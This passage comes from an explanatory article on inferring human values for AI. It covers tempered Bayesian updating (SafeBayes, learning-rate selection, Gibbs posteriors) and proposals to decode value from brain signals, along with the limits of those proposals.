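2. Take one value of $\eta$ from the grid. Predict the first observation from the prior, update at that $\eta$, predict the second observation, and continue in this way to the end of the data.
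3. For each prediction, compute the loss, which is minus the log of the probability assigned to what actually happened. Average this loss over the current tempered posterior.
4. Add up the losses, repeat the process for every other $\eta$ on the grid, and keep the one with the smallest total. If several tie, keep the largest.

In step 3, SafeBayes averages the losses of the individual reward functions rather than scoring their averaged prediction. Suppose the lunch learner is evenly split between a reward function that gives the next choice a probability of 73% and one that gives it 27%. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. SafeBayes averages the two separate losses, 0.31 and 1.31, and gets 0.81. The extra 0.12 penalizes spreading probability over reward functions that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen report that scoring the averaged prediction, the more standard Bayesian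 approach, tends to select an $\eta$ close to 1 and doesn't improve predictions when the model is wrong.

With 1,000 observations and 25 learning rates, the procedure requires computing 25,000 posteriors. Zafar and Nicholls consider it infeasible for models that can take hours to fit once.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the learner predicts a number $Y$ from up to 50 other numbers. $Y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner compares models that use none of the numbers, the first one, the first two, and so on. All the models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

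In one version of the experiment, this assumption is true. In the other, each data point depends on a coin toss. On heads, $Y$ and all the predictors are exactly 0. On tails, the point is drawn as before but with twice the noise variance, which keeps the average variance the same. The best model still uses the first four predictors with the right coefficients. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the learner should find.

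Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. When the noise assumption was true, ordinary Bayes did very well and SafeBayes did slightly worse. When half the points were at zero, ordinary Bayes favoured models with too many predictors and was overconfident about its accuracy. Its squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable until around 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but took much longer to do so when the learner considered up to 100 predictors instead of 50.

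SafeBayes consistently chose an $\eta$ below 1 and soon found the right number of predictors. It needed about twice as many observations as in the version with correct assumptions, which is reasonable when half of the observations carry almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4. Ordinary Bayes also did well in that experiment when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, so the extra data had caused its errors.

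Ordinary Bayes fails here because it predicts with an average over many models, and that average can get a better log score than the best single model even if every model in it is worse than that one. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Models with too many predictors follow the noisy points too closely and therefore underestimate the noise. At zero they all make nearly the same prediction, and the low noise estimate makes that prediction narrow, which suits the many points there. Elsewhere their predictions differ, so the average is wide, which suits the noisy points. A good log score for the average does not guarantee a small squared error, because the link between the two holds only for single models.

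SafeBayes scores the models separately, so disagreement among them raises the total loss. A lower $\eta$ reduces this loss by keeping the learner from following the noise so closely, so SafeBayes selects it.

Wu and Martin explain more generally why a small enough $\eta$ helps. In the notation of reward inference, let $q(x)$ be the real frequency of choice $x$ and $R^\dagger$ the pseudo-true reward, and imagine a learner that uses the artificial observation model

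$$p^{(\eta)}_R(x)=q(x)\left(\frac{p_R(x)}{p_{R^\dagger}(x)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Nobody can write this model down, since $q$ is unknown. But $q(x)$ and $p_{R^\dagger}(x)$ are the same for every $R$, so they cancel from the posterior, and ordinary updating with the artificial model gives exactly the tempered posterior. The artificial model reproduces the real frequencies at $R=R^\dagger$, so by this standard it is correct. The argument requires $\eta$ to be small enough that the artificial probabilities never add up to more than 1, which for the two-reward lunch learner means at most about 0.20.

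Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example, and they say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar trouble. The effect is smaller but still present when the easy points are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Changing the prior rarely helped. One standard prior worked well until they increased the share of easy points.

### Missing the best reward, or finding it when it is wrong

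SafeBayes repairs the problem in the regression, where the learner's set of models contains the right answer but ordinary Bayes misses it. It does not repair the problem at the lunch counter, where ordinary Bayes finds the reward function that predicts best, but that reward function is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2012 theorem showing that, under fairly strong conditions, an averaged version of the SafeBayes posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence. For the lunch buyer, it therefore concentrates on a preference for B.

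On average, SafeBayes would not slow the two-reward learner down. The expected loss on the next choice is 0.76 under the wrong reward and 0.86 under the true one, so the total loss is lower when the learner has placed more probability on the wrong reward. The wrong reward usually fits the data better, so a higher $\eta$ gives it more probability on average, and $\eta=1$ has the smallest expected total loss, though a lower value can do better in individual runs by chance. If the learner can infer any reward difference, a higher $\eta$ again tends to give a lower total loss, because it narrows the posterior faster around the best-predicting value of −0.20.

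Reward inference could still have the problem that SafeBayes repairs. A learner might score options by dozens of features and assume that people are equally reliable in easy and hard decisions, which resembles assuming the same noise everywhere. SafeBayes might well help such a learner, but no published study appears to have applied it to reward inference.

A method that does temper the likelihood in IRL has a different purpose. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers rewards that can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. It searches through candidate reward functions and moves from $R_1$ to $R_2$ with probability

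$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D\mid R_2)}{P(D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right),$$

where $1/T$ plays the part of $\eta$. Without tempering, the likelihood ratio can be so extreme that the prior hardly matters. A higher temperature $T$ smooths out the differences between neighbouring candidates and preserves the influence of the prior. The aim is a better search, not protection against a wrong human model.

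### Other ways to choose the learning rate

Wu and Martin compare SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker choose $\eta$ so that a tempered update on real data moves the learner as far from its prior as an ordinary update would if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the width of the posterior to the spread of estimates across randomly reweighted versions of the data. Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust $\eta$ until 95% of the resulting 95% intervals contain the original estimate.

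Wu and Martin tested the four methods on a regression with uneven noise and on a medical problem in which patients report whether a treatment helped. In the medical problem, the learner estimates how much a measurement such as blood pressure must improve before half of the patients say yes. It assumes that the chance of a yes follows a logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but the real curve has a different shape. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the right answer in the most severe version of each test, with 400 observations.

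| Method | Uneven noise | Wrong curve |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 84% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 69% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 95% | 24% |

A good choice of $\eta$ can correct the posterior's width when the noise is uneven, and the posterior already centres on the right coefficients. When the curve is wrong, the posterior centres on the wrong threshold, so SafeBayes's coverage fell as its intervals narrowed, from 75% with 100 patients to 56% with 200 and 29% with 400. With 400 patients, the average squared error was about 0.25 under all four methods.

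The lunch buyer example resembles the medical problem, except that the learner can't detect the mismatch. If the learner can infer any reward difference, it can fit the data perfectly and its posterior already has the right width, so all four methods would tend to leave $\eta$ near 1.

Zafar and Nicholls propose a rule that needs less computation. They simulate data from the fitted model and choose the lowest $\eta$ at which the real data still pass a test of whether they look typical of the simulated data. The rule improved predictions in all their examples, which concern changes in the meanings of words, but they say it is easy to construct cases where it fails. Like the other rules, it cannot detect an error that does not affect the predictions.

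### What happens to the learning rate as data accumulate

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) studies how the chosen $\eta$ changes with the sample size $n$. In its simulations, an outcome depended on three variables but the learner knew about only two, so the third acted as extra noise that the model left out. As the sample grew from 100 to 5,000, SafeBayes settled on a constant $\eta$, while Bayesian cross-validation reduced it roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

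Bayesian cross-validation leaves out each observation in turn and scores the prediction for it, averaged over the posterior. A wider posterior widens this prediction, which compensates for the noise missing from the model. To keep the posterior wide as data accumulate, the method has to keep lowering $\eta$.

Ray and colleagues prove that $1/n$ is a threshold for how fast $\eta$ can shrink before the usual theory fails. Under certain regularity conditions, if $\eta$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, so more data still makes the learner certain, only more slowly. If $\eta$ shrinks as fast as $1/n$, this result fails, because the total weight of the data stops growing and the prior never loses its influence. Ray and colleagues treat this as a limit on the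 theory, but it may be an advantage for a learner with a wrong human model. Miller and Dunson's rule keeps the log odds below a ceiling in this way.

Cross-validation would protect the two-reward lunch learner. The learner's averaged prediction matches the real 55% share of B when it gives the wrong reward a probability of 61%. With plenty of data, cross-validation would typically hold the learner at that level of doubt by choosing an $\eta$ of about $4.4/n$. This protection disappears if the learner can infer any value for the reward difference, because a difference of −0.20 predicts the 55% share without a wide posterior. The learner's model then fits as well as a correct one would. In Ray and colleagues' simulations with a correct model, cross-validation made $\eta$ effectively infinite about half the time, which puts all the probability on a single value.

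Ray and colleagues also used survey data on the wages of 28,155 American men. SafeBayes overwhelmingly chose an $\eta$ close to 1, even after they removed a term for work experience that greatly affects the other estimates. So SafeBayes does not always slow updating when a model omits something important.

### Tempering when the learner can check its beliefs

Slower updating is more useful to a learner that can test its conclusions. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) applies slower updating to the search for the input that maximises an unknown function. The algorithm fits a model to the points it has tried, then uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to decide which point to try next. If the model is overconfident, the search can stay near the first good point it found.

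Li and Luo prove a bound on the total regret, the sum of the shortfalls between the best possible value and the values the search obtains. Lowering a fixed $\eta$ reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise. Another part comes from smoothing over real features of the function, and this prevents very small learning rates from always being better. In practice, they let $\eta$ vary and reduce it when the model's actual errors exceed the errors it predicts. If the model has a lasting average squared error of $b^2$ on top of noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and its own uncertainty shrinks to zero, their $\eta$ approaches

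$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+b^2}}.$$

When the two sources of error are equal, this is 0.71. The regret bound doesn't cover the varying $\eta$.

Li and Luo tested the method on 61 benchmark problems with several kinds of noise and several rules for choosing the next point. In the most favourable setting, tempering gave a better final result than ordinary updating on 39 problems and a worse one on 17. Its wins outnumbered its losses in nine of twelve settings, though the results were mixed when the noise had heavy tails.

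These gains depend on feedback that the lunch learner lacks. The search measures the function itself at every step, so a less confident algorithm tries more places, and the new measurements reveal its errors. A reward learner that only observes orders never measures how much the person enjoys either lunch. Tempering would help it in a similar way only if the added uncertainty led it to ask questions or observe the person under different conditions.

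### Evidence in favour of sharper posteriors

Slower updating does not always help. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studies Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action in a game. The system keeps a posterior over the network's weights and explores by sampling networks from it. The study raised this posterior to the power $1/T$. A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the posterior, so the system understates its uncertainty.

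Lower temperatures gave better scores across the four small Atari-style games tested, even though one might expect them to harm exploration. This held even in the game where the other settings had been tuned at $T=1$. On a separate task designed to require exploration, an ensemble of networks, each a single best fit, also did better than samples from the full posterior.

The power applied to the prior as well as the likelihood, so this is not a clean test of $\eta$ above 1. Van der Vaart and colleagues found that the prior was a large part of the problem. The usual bell-curve prior makes large network weights too improbable. A prior with heavier tails improved the scores at $T=1$, and in three games a prior learned from other games nearly closed the gap between $T=1$ and the sharpest posterior. Lowering $\eta$ would have given a bad prior more influence.

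Their assumed likelihood was also wrong, since statistical tests rejected its bell-curve assumption about prediction errors in every environment they checked. When they replaced the bell curve with distributions fitted to the real errors, $T=1$ did better than the sharpest posterior in three of the four games, and the system learned nothing in the fourth. All these versions scored much lower than those in which they changed only the prior. A more accurate likelihood can evidently be harder for a neural network to learn from. These results are scores in games whose rewards the system observes, so they don't show how $\eta$ affects the recovery of a person's values. They do suggest that a designer should find out whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong before deciding to trust the data less.

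### Why a lower learning rate is not a lower $\beta$

In some models, tempering is equivalent to assuming that people are less reliable. Li and Luo point out that for measurements with bell-curve noise, a learning rate of $\eta$ has the same effect as dividing the assumed noise variance by $\eta$.

The equivalent for choices would seem to be a lower rationality parameter $\beta$. If the lunch learner considers only reward differences of 1 and −1, it is equivalent: lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes each choice shift the log odds by 0.1, as lowering $\eta$ to 0.1 does. The results differ once the learner can infer any difference. With a flat prior and 10,000 choices, of which 45% are A, the learner reaches these conclusions:

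| Settings | Inferred difference | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta=1$, $\beta=1$ | −0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| $\eta=0.1$, $\beta=1$ | −0.20 | 0.06 | 3.2 |
| $\eta=1$, $\beta=0.1$ | −2.0 | 0.20 | 10 |

Changing $\beta$ only rescales the rewards. Lowering it therefore multiplies both the estimate and its uncertainty by 10, which leaves the learner's confidence that the person prefers B unchanged. But the estimated preference is now strong, so the learner would give up as much as 2 units of reward to provide B. Tempering leaves the estimate unchanged and increases its uncertainty.

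Lowering $\beta$ only for suspect judgements, as Horter and colleagues do, can change which option comes out ahead, because those judgements then count less than the rest. A single $\eta$ reduces the weight of every judgement equally.

### Losses that change what the learner converges to

To change the limit itself, the learner can replace the log score with another loss $\ell$. It then updates by

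$$P_\ell(R\mid D)\ \propto\ \exp\big(-\eta\,\ell(D,R)\big)\,P(R).$$

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. The ordinary posterior is the special case in which $\eta=1$ and the loss is minus the log-likelihood. Jewson's review covers many alternative losses, most of which limit the penalty for observations that are almost impossible under the model. Many of them still lead to the true parameters if the model is correct, but when it is wrong, different losses generally lead to different parameters, even with the same model and data.

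Some of these alternatives would not change what the learner infers about the lunch buyer. Squared error between the predicted probabilities and the actual choices, for example, is smallest on average when the predicted share of A equals the real share, so the learner would again infer −0.20. A loss of this kind can change the result only if the model cannot match all the choice frequencies at once.

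Suppose someone values each minute saved on a journey at 1 and chooses between a faster and a slower route. The routes differ by one minute half the time and by ten minutes the other half. The learner uses a Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ and infers a single value per minute. The person follows this model except for one quirk. The table shows the value the learner infers with unlimited data for each of two possible quirks.

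| The person's quirk | Log score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the wrong button 5% of the time | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Takes the slower route 55% of the time when only one minute is at stake | 0.42 | 0.28 |

If the person sometimes presses the wrong button, squared error gives a much better answer. The log score shrinks the estimate to accommodate high-stakes slips, as in the earlier example. These slips have less influence on squared error, which can never exceed 1 for a single choice. If the person instead has a habit that affects only small decisions, squared error gives a worse answer, because the ten-minute choices are then the ones that follow the model, and the log score gives them more weight.

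The same difficulty affects methods that look for bad data. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) looks for parameters that fit well once the learner has reweighted the data within a set limit. This limit is a total variation distance, roughly the share of the data that the learner may discount. The approach makes sense if a few faulty observations disagree with a sound majority. But if most raters prefer a fluent answer because they missed its error, the method may discount the careful minority instead.

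Wu and Martin found a loss that worked in their medical problem. They dropped the logistic curve and scored each threshold by how often it disagreed with patients' reports of whether the treatment had helped. The threshold they wanted is, by definition, the one with the fewest disagreements on average. When SafeBayes chose $\eta$, the average squared error fell from 0.37 with 100 patients to 0.08 with 400, but the intervals were too narrow and contained the correct threshold only 62% of the time. Syring and Martin's method gave intervals that contained it 96% of the time, but its error was larger, at 0.19.

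This worked because the researchers could define the target in terms of what patients reported. A comparable loss for reward inference would have to be smallest at the person's real reward function. To build one, researchers would need to know how the person's values lead to their choices, which is the part of the human model they are unsure about.

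## The proposal to read value from brain activity

The lunch buyer's orders depend on time pressure and the menu as well as on what the buyer likes. The fourth response is to look for evidence of value before hurry and habit affect the order. If brain activity reflects how much a person values each lunch, recording it might reveal a preference for A that the orders don't show.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) develops this idea for the large models behind chatbots and image generators. Donoso writes $B(t)$ for a person's brain activity over time and $A(t)$ for the person's observable actions. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, $A(t)$ is a partial view of $B(t)$. Brain recordings are also partial, but they may contain things that never show up in behaviour, such as hesitation or an option the person considered and rejected.

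Donoso would record people's brains while they rate a model's answers, and then train the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)+w\,B(x,y)-k\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $r$ is the usual reward model fitted to ratings. $B(x,y)$ is a number extracted from activity in the brain's valuation regions, and $w$ is its weight. The last term keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the earlier policy $\pi_0$. Training uses far more answers than people could read, so a second model would predict $B$ for answers that nobody has seen. Donoso has not tested the method and means it to supplement ratings, not replace them.

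These regions include the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, which responds to expected rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which seems to put very different goods on a common scale. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, varies with the size of rewards and how much people will pay. Some of these responses are automatic, and Donoso thinks this gives them a degree of objectivity that ratings lack.

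Other researchers have made related proposals. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) appeals to the "reward function" of the brain's dopamine system and argues that passively recording brain activity would spare human teachers effort. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that researchers could infer the brain's reward functions, then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression and power-seeking. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposed that knowledge of the emotional systems humans share with other mammals could give a machine a better prior about human values.

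Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, have a different motive. People with motor neurone disease may have clear preferences but be unable to speak or type. A brain signal could be useful for them even if it is less accurate than an ordinary rating, which they may be unable to give.

### How researchers build a value decoder

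The first step is to record brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the timing of activity to the millisecond, but it locates that activity only roughly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, but it is slow and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the outer part of the brain to detect changes in blood flow. Surgically implanted electrodes can record single cells. EEG and fNIRS are cheap and wearable, but they mainly record the brain's outer layers, so they are poorly suited to measuring the ventral striatum.

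Next, the researchers pair each recording $n_i$ with a label $y_i$, such as 1 if the person chose lunch A and 0 if they chose B. They then fit a function $f$ that predicts the label from the recording, typically by minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log f(n_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-f(n_i)\big)\Big].$$

Finally, they test $f$ on trials that they held out of the fitting.

This procedure never uses true value. With enough data and a flexible enough $f$, the decoder's output approaches $P(y=1\mid n)$, the share of trials with activity $n$ that were labeled 1. Its average over all trials therefore equals the share of all trials labeled 1. For the hurried lunch buyer, the decoder's average probability for A would be 45%. Converting this into a reward difference with the Bradley–Terry formula would give −0.20 again.

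Testing a decoder on held-out orders has the same weakness. A decoder that read the buyer's values perfectly would output A every day and match only 45% of the orders, while one that always output B would match 55%. Researchers who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would keep the second, which is wrong about what the buyer values.

A decoder inherits the observation model behind its labels, so other labels bring other assumptions. Training on ratings assumes that people can judge what they are rating. Training on payoffs, such as amounts of money or juice, assumes that the person or animal wants more of them. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes mapping fNIRS signals to how well an artificial agent performs, which equates doing the task well with doing what the observer wants.

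The decoder also needs its own observation model of how values produce brain signals. Researchers could, for example, train it on days when the lunch buyer isn't rushed and use it on days when they are. This would keep the effect of the hurry out of the labels, but it would work only if the same brain activity reflected the same values on both kinds of day.

### Predicting a monkey's choice

Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, trained decoders on recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey looked at two pictures, each worth between one and five drops of juice, and pressed a lever to choose one. The data came from 23 sessions, averaging about 28 cells and 630 trials each. For each cell, Rouse and colleagues counted the electrical spikes in twelve 50-millisecond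 intervals, from just before the monkey saw the second picture until 400 milliseconds afterwards.

The decoder, a small neural network, predicted whether the monkey would choose the first picture it saw or the second. The decoder scored 1 if it matched the monkey's choice and 0 otherwise, so the label was the choice itself. It became nearly perfect on the training trials. It did worse on held-out trials but still beat chance, even when it had learned from only 20% of a session, or about 126 trials, supplemented with copies of those trials with added noise.

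When one picture was worth much more juice than the other, the monkeys almost always chose it, but the decoder predicted that choice far less often. A rule that always predicted the more valuable picture would have been more accurate on these trials without any brain data. Rouse and colleagues suggest that they may need to record more cells, or that another part of the brain might work better.

The result most relevant to reading value comes from trials in which both pictures were worth the same amount of juice. The decoder still predicted the monkey's choices better than chance, and Rouse and colleagues conclude that it can detect the monkey's subjective sense of value as it fluctuates from trial to trial. It may instead have detected the decision as it formed. The decoder was trained on choices, and it relied most on activity more than 200 milliseconds after the monkey saw the second picture,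 when the monkey already had all the information it needed to decide. Rouse and colleagues did find information about the pictures' values inside the trained network, so the decoder picked up something related to value, but this doesn't explain how it predicted choices between pictures of equal value.

They also tried to predict choices earlier in the trial by forecasting the rest of the brain activity from its first part. The forecasts helped only if the forecasting model's input also included which pictures the monkey was looking at. The decoder then did well even with very little real brain activity, so much of its early success probably came from the information about the pictures.

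### Predicting whether a person is satisfied

Zhang and colleagues recorded EEG from ten people, who each judged 130 computer-generated images. Participants read a text prompt, saw the image for three seconds, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with it. They then rated the image again, and the researchers dropped trials where the two ratings disagreed. The decoder used two seconds of activity ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude signals from the movement.

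The best decoder, which started from a model already trained on a large collection of EEG recordings, agreed with the ratings 80.68% of the time. A much simpler classifier reached 77.85%. The researchers balanced satisfied and unsatisfied cases, so guessing would give about 50%.

They then used the decoder to control an image generator. When the decoder estimated that the viewer was probably unsatisfied, a second model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again. Participants reported higher satisfaction on average than in the baseline settings. But if the decoder misjudges liked and disliked images equally often, it will reject about one in five images that the viewer likes.

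Dropping inconsistent ratings gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the cases in which people were unsure what they thought, where a brain signal might add the most to a rating. Zhang and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that ambiguous judgements don't produce the clear error signals a decoder needs.

Many of the prompts also set objective requirements, such as a particular number of objects. A viewer who asked for four apples and got five would notice a mistake whether or not they liked the picture. Some of the decoder's accuracy could therefore come from detecting mistakes rather than how much the viewer valued the image.

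### Using error signals as rewards for a robot

Noticing a mistake produces a characteristic EEG response called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles to a goal. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that an observer had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of $1-p$ in addition to its rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

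The decoder learned from an older EEG dataset in which 12 people watched a real robot and each trial was labeled by whether the robot made an error. When trained on eleven of the people, it usually classified between 70% and 90% of the twelfth person's trials correctly. Late in training with the decoder's feedback, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 0% when it received only rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and in 54% when engineers added a detailed, hand-designed reward.

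An unreliable decoder can still be useful here because random mistakes average out. If it correctly identifies 80% of good moves and 80% of bad ones, good moves receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad moves 0.2, so the arm can learn the difference with enough practice. But if observers' brains reliably respond to a safe but unexpected detour as an error, more training will strengthen the arm's tendency to avoid that detour.

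Kim and colleagues trained the simulated arm by replaying recorded signals from the 12 people, who never saw the arm. The experiment therefore tests whether feedback this noisy can train a robot, but not whether the arm learned movements that these people would have preferred.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) varied the weight on the brain signal in another obstacle task. The average success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3, and 14% at 0.5, though results varied greatly between runs. The arm had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, and the researchers suggest that it had become too cautious. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best, so the right weight seems to depend heavily on the task and on how the signal enters the reward.

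*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) replaces EEG with fNIRS. It uses the signal both as a reward and to decide which past experiences the robot should learn from most.

### What else the signal could represent

Activity can depend on value without measuring it. Dopamine cells are the best-known example. In conditioning experiments, they behave much as if they were reporting a prediction error,

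$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received and $V(s)$ is the reward the animal expects from state $s$ onwards. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, simulates an animal that sees a cue ten steps before a reward of 1, with a discount rate of 0.98. On the first trial, the error is 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. After 300 trials, it is 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, because the animal now expects the reward. If the reward fails to arrive, the error is −1. A decoder that treated this signal as the value of the reward would conclude that a reward becomes worthless once the animal can rely on it.

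EEG signals raise similar problems. Poole and Lee note that a large positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event is linked to surprise and attention, and grows as the event becomes rarer. A decoder that relied on this peak might give an unusual answer a high score simply because it was unusual.

Even the valuation regions respond to more than value. Donoso cites studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects confidence, and others in which the ventral striatum drives people to seek out novelty. Suppose that a region's activity is the sum of how much a person likes something and how confident they are about it, and that confidence equals the strength of the feeling in either direction. Something they like by 2 produces activity of 4. Something neutral produces 0, but so does something they dislike by 2, because the dislike and the confidence cancel out. A decoder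 with access only to this region could not tell the neutral thing from the disliked one.

The person's current goal can also change the signal. In most experiments, people try to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits their task. In 2019, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav separated the two by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option. Both choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the goal, not on how rewarding it was. So under Donoso's proposal, a rater looking for harmful answers might show a strong "value" response on finding one.

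The usual reply is to measure the other variables and control for them. Donoso suggests recording several regions at once to separate value from novelty, salience, effort and the person's internal state. Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals of expected reward, so their result doesn't rule out a decoder that targets those signals. But to know whether the controls have worked, researchers need situations in which value varies independently of the other variables, and some way of knowing the value in those situations.

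Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and Donoso acknowledges that it is not straightforward. Suppose a region becomes active on 80% of occasions when people see something they value and on 40% of occasions when they see something surprising. If the two are equally common and never overlap, activity in the region means there is a 67% chance that the person values what they saw. If surprising things are four times as common, the chance falls to 33%. A decoder that worked in a laboratory could therefore mislead elsewhere, even if the brain responded in the same way.

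### Apparent value signals from slow drift

Brain recordings often drift over a session as the electrodes move or the subject gets tired. An animal's estimates of value also change slowly while it is learning. Two slow changes can look related by chance, and in 2018 Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that this can make unrelated neurons look as though they encode the values of actions. They used a method that avoids this problem to reanalyse earlier recordings from neurons thought to encode action values, and did not detect any encoding of action values.

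Suppose that a neuron's activity and an animal's estimate of value are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.95 between one trial and the next. With 200 trials, a correlation between them above about 0.14 in either direction would count as significant in a standard test that treats the trials as independent. But chance correlations between series this slow have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the test would wrongly identify more than half of such neurons as value neurons. Recording 2,000 trials would not lower this error rate, because the threshold and the chance correlations shrink at the same rate.

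The monkey experiment is partly protected from this because the pictures changed at random from trial to trial, so slow drift could not easily track their values. The predictions on equal-value trials are more vulnerable, because the monkey's habits could have changed during the session. For example, a monkey might choose the first picture 70% of the time in the first half of a session and 30% in the second, while an unrelated neuron happens to fire faster in the second half. A decoder trained on randomly selected trials from the whole session can use the neuron to tell the halves apart, and will predict 70% of the held-out choices correctly. If it is trained on the first half and tested on the second, it will keep predicting the first picture and be right only 30% of the time.

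Rouse and colleagues split their trials at random. They did not expect the monkeys to learn during a session, because the monkeys already knew the pictures, but they agree that keeping the original order would have been more realistic. It would also show how much of the decoder's success on equal-value trials could be due to drift.

### Whether the brain computes values at all

Hayden and Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally represent economic value, a single quantity that puts all goods on one scale. It could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. An animal that learned this way could make consistent choices, which an economist could describe with a reward function even if no part of the animal's brain computed one.

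If so, a decoder could still predict choices, because the brain activity that produces a choice must carry information about it. But the brain would contain no separate quantity closer to the person's values than their behaviour is. The decoder would only predict the same choices earlier, including the mistaken ones.

Defenders of value signals can cite many studies in which brain activity tracks the value of very different goods, and experiments in which damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts value-based decisions. These findings fit the idea of a common scale, but damage to a region that selected actions directly might also disrupt such decisions. The dispute matters much more for a proposal to correct people's choices by consulting the values behind them than for a device that only has to detect whether a person is about to reject an image.

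### When brain evidence bears on what is good for a person

Even a perfect reading of motivation might not show what benefits someone. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull a reward exerts, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. They argue that drug cues can come to produce intense wanting without a matching increase in liking. A decoder trained on what people pursue would then give the drug a high value, even for a person who no longer enjoys it and wishes they could stop.

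Zhu uses a model of a person with both long-run and short-run interests to examine what brain data could contribute in such cases. The utility that drives the person's behaviour is

$$U^{\text{impl}}=\lambda\,u^L+(1-\lambda)\,u^S,$$

where $u^L$ is long-run utility, $u^S$ is short-run utility, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the long run. Suppose that smoking a cigarette is worth −2 in the long run and 3 in the short run, and that not smoking is worth 0. At $\lambda=0.8$, smoking is worth −1 and the person is inclined not to smoke. If the sight of a cigarette packet lowers $\lambda$ to 0.3, smoking is worth 1.5 and they are inclined to light up.

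An economist could also explain the smoking as a stable plan made by someone who has weighed the future costs and decided that smoking is worth it. Both accounts can predict the same uptake, the same response to expected price changes and even the same stated wish to stop. When they do, choices alone can't distinguish them. Zhu proves that brain data can if, for the same choices, the two accounts predict different patterns in the quantities that the brain signals encode, but no amount of brain data will help if the predicted patterns are the same.

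The proof assumes that researchers have decided in advance which relationships between these quantities and the signals to allow. If they assume only that a stronger signal means more of the quantity, they can rank the values but can't tell how far apart they are. That would seriously limit a machine that has to weigh a small benefit against a large risk.

Zhu concludes that brain data can inform judgements about welfare only under four conditions:

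1. The signal must be a valid measure of the quantity in question across the relevant kinds of task and person, and other explanations must not fit it equally well.
2. The model of how the person decides must be specific enough that researchers can rule out rivals with different implications for welfare, or at least acknowledge them.
3. Researchers must state and defend their standard of welfare, such as long-run preferences or experienced pleasure.
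4. Any use in policy must deal with fairness, privacy and whether it is legitimate to classify people by their brain activity.

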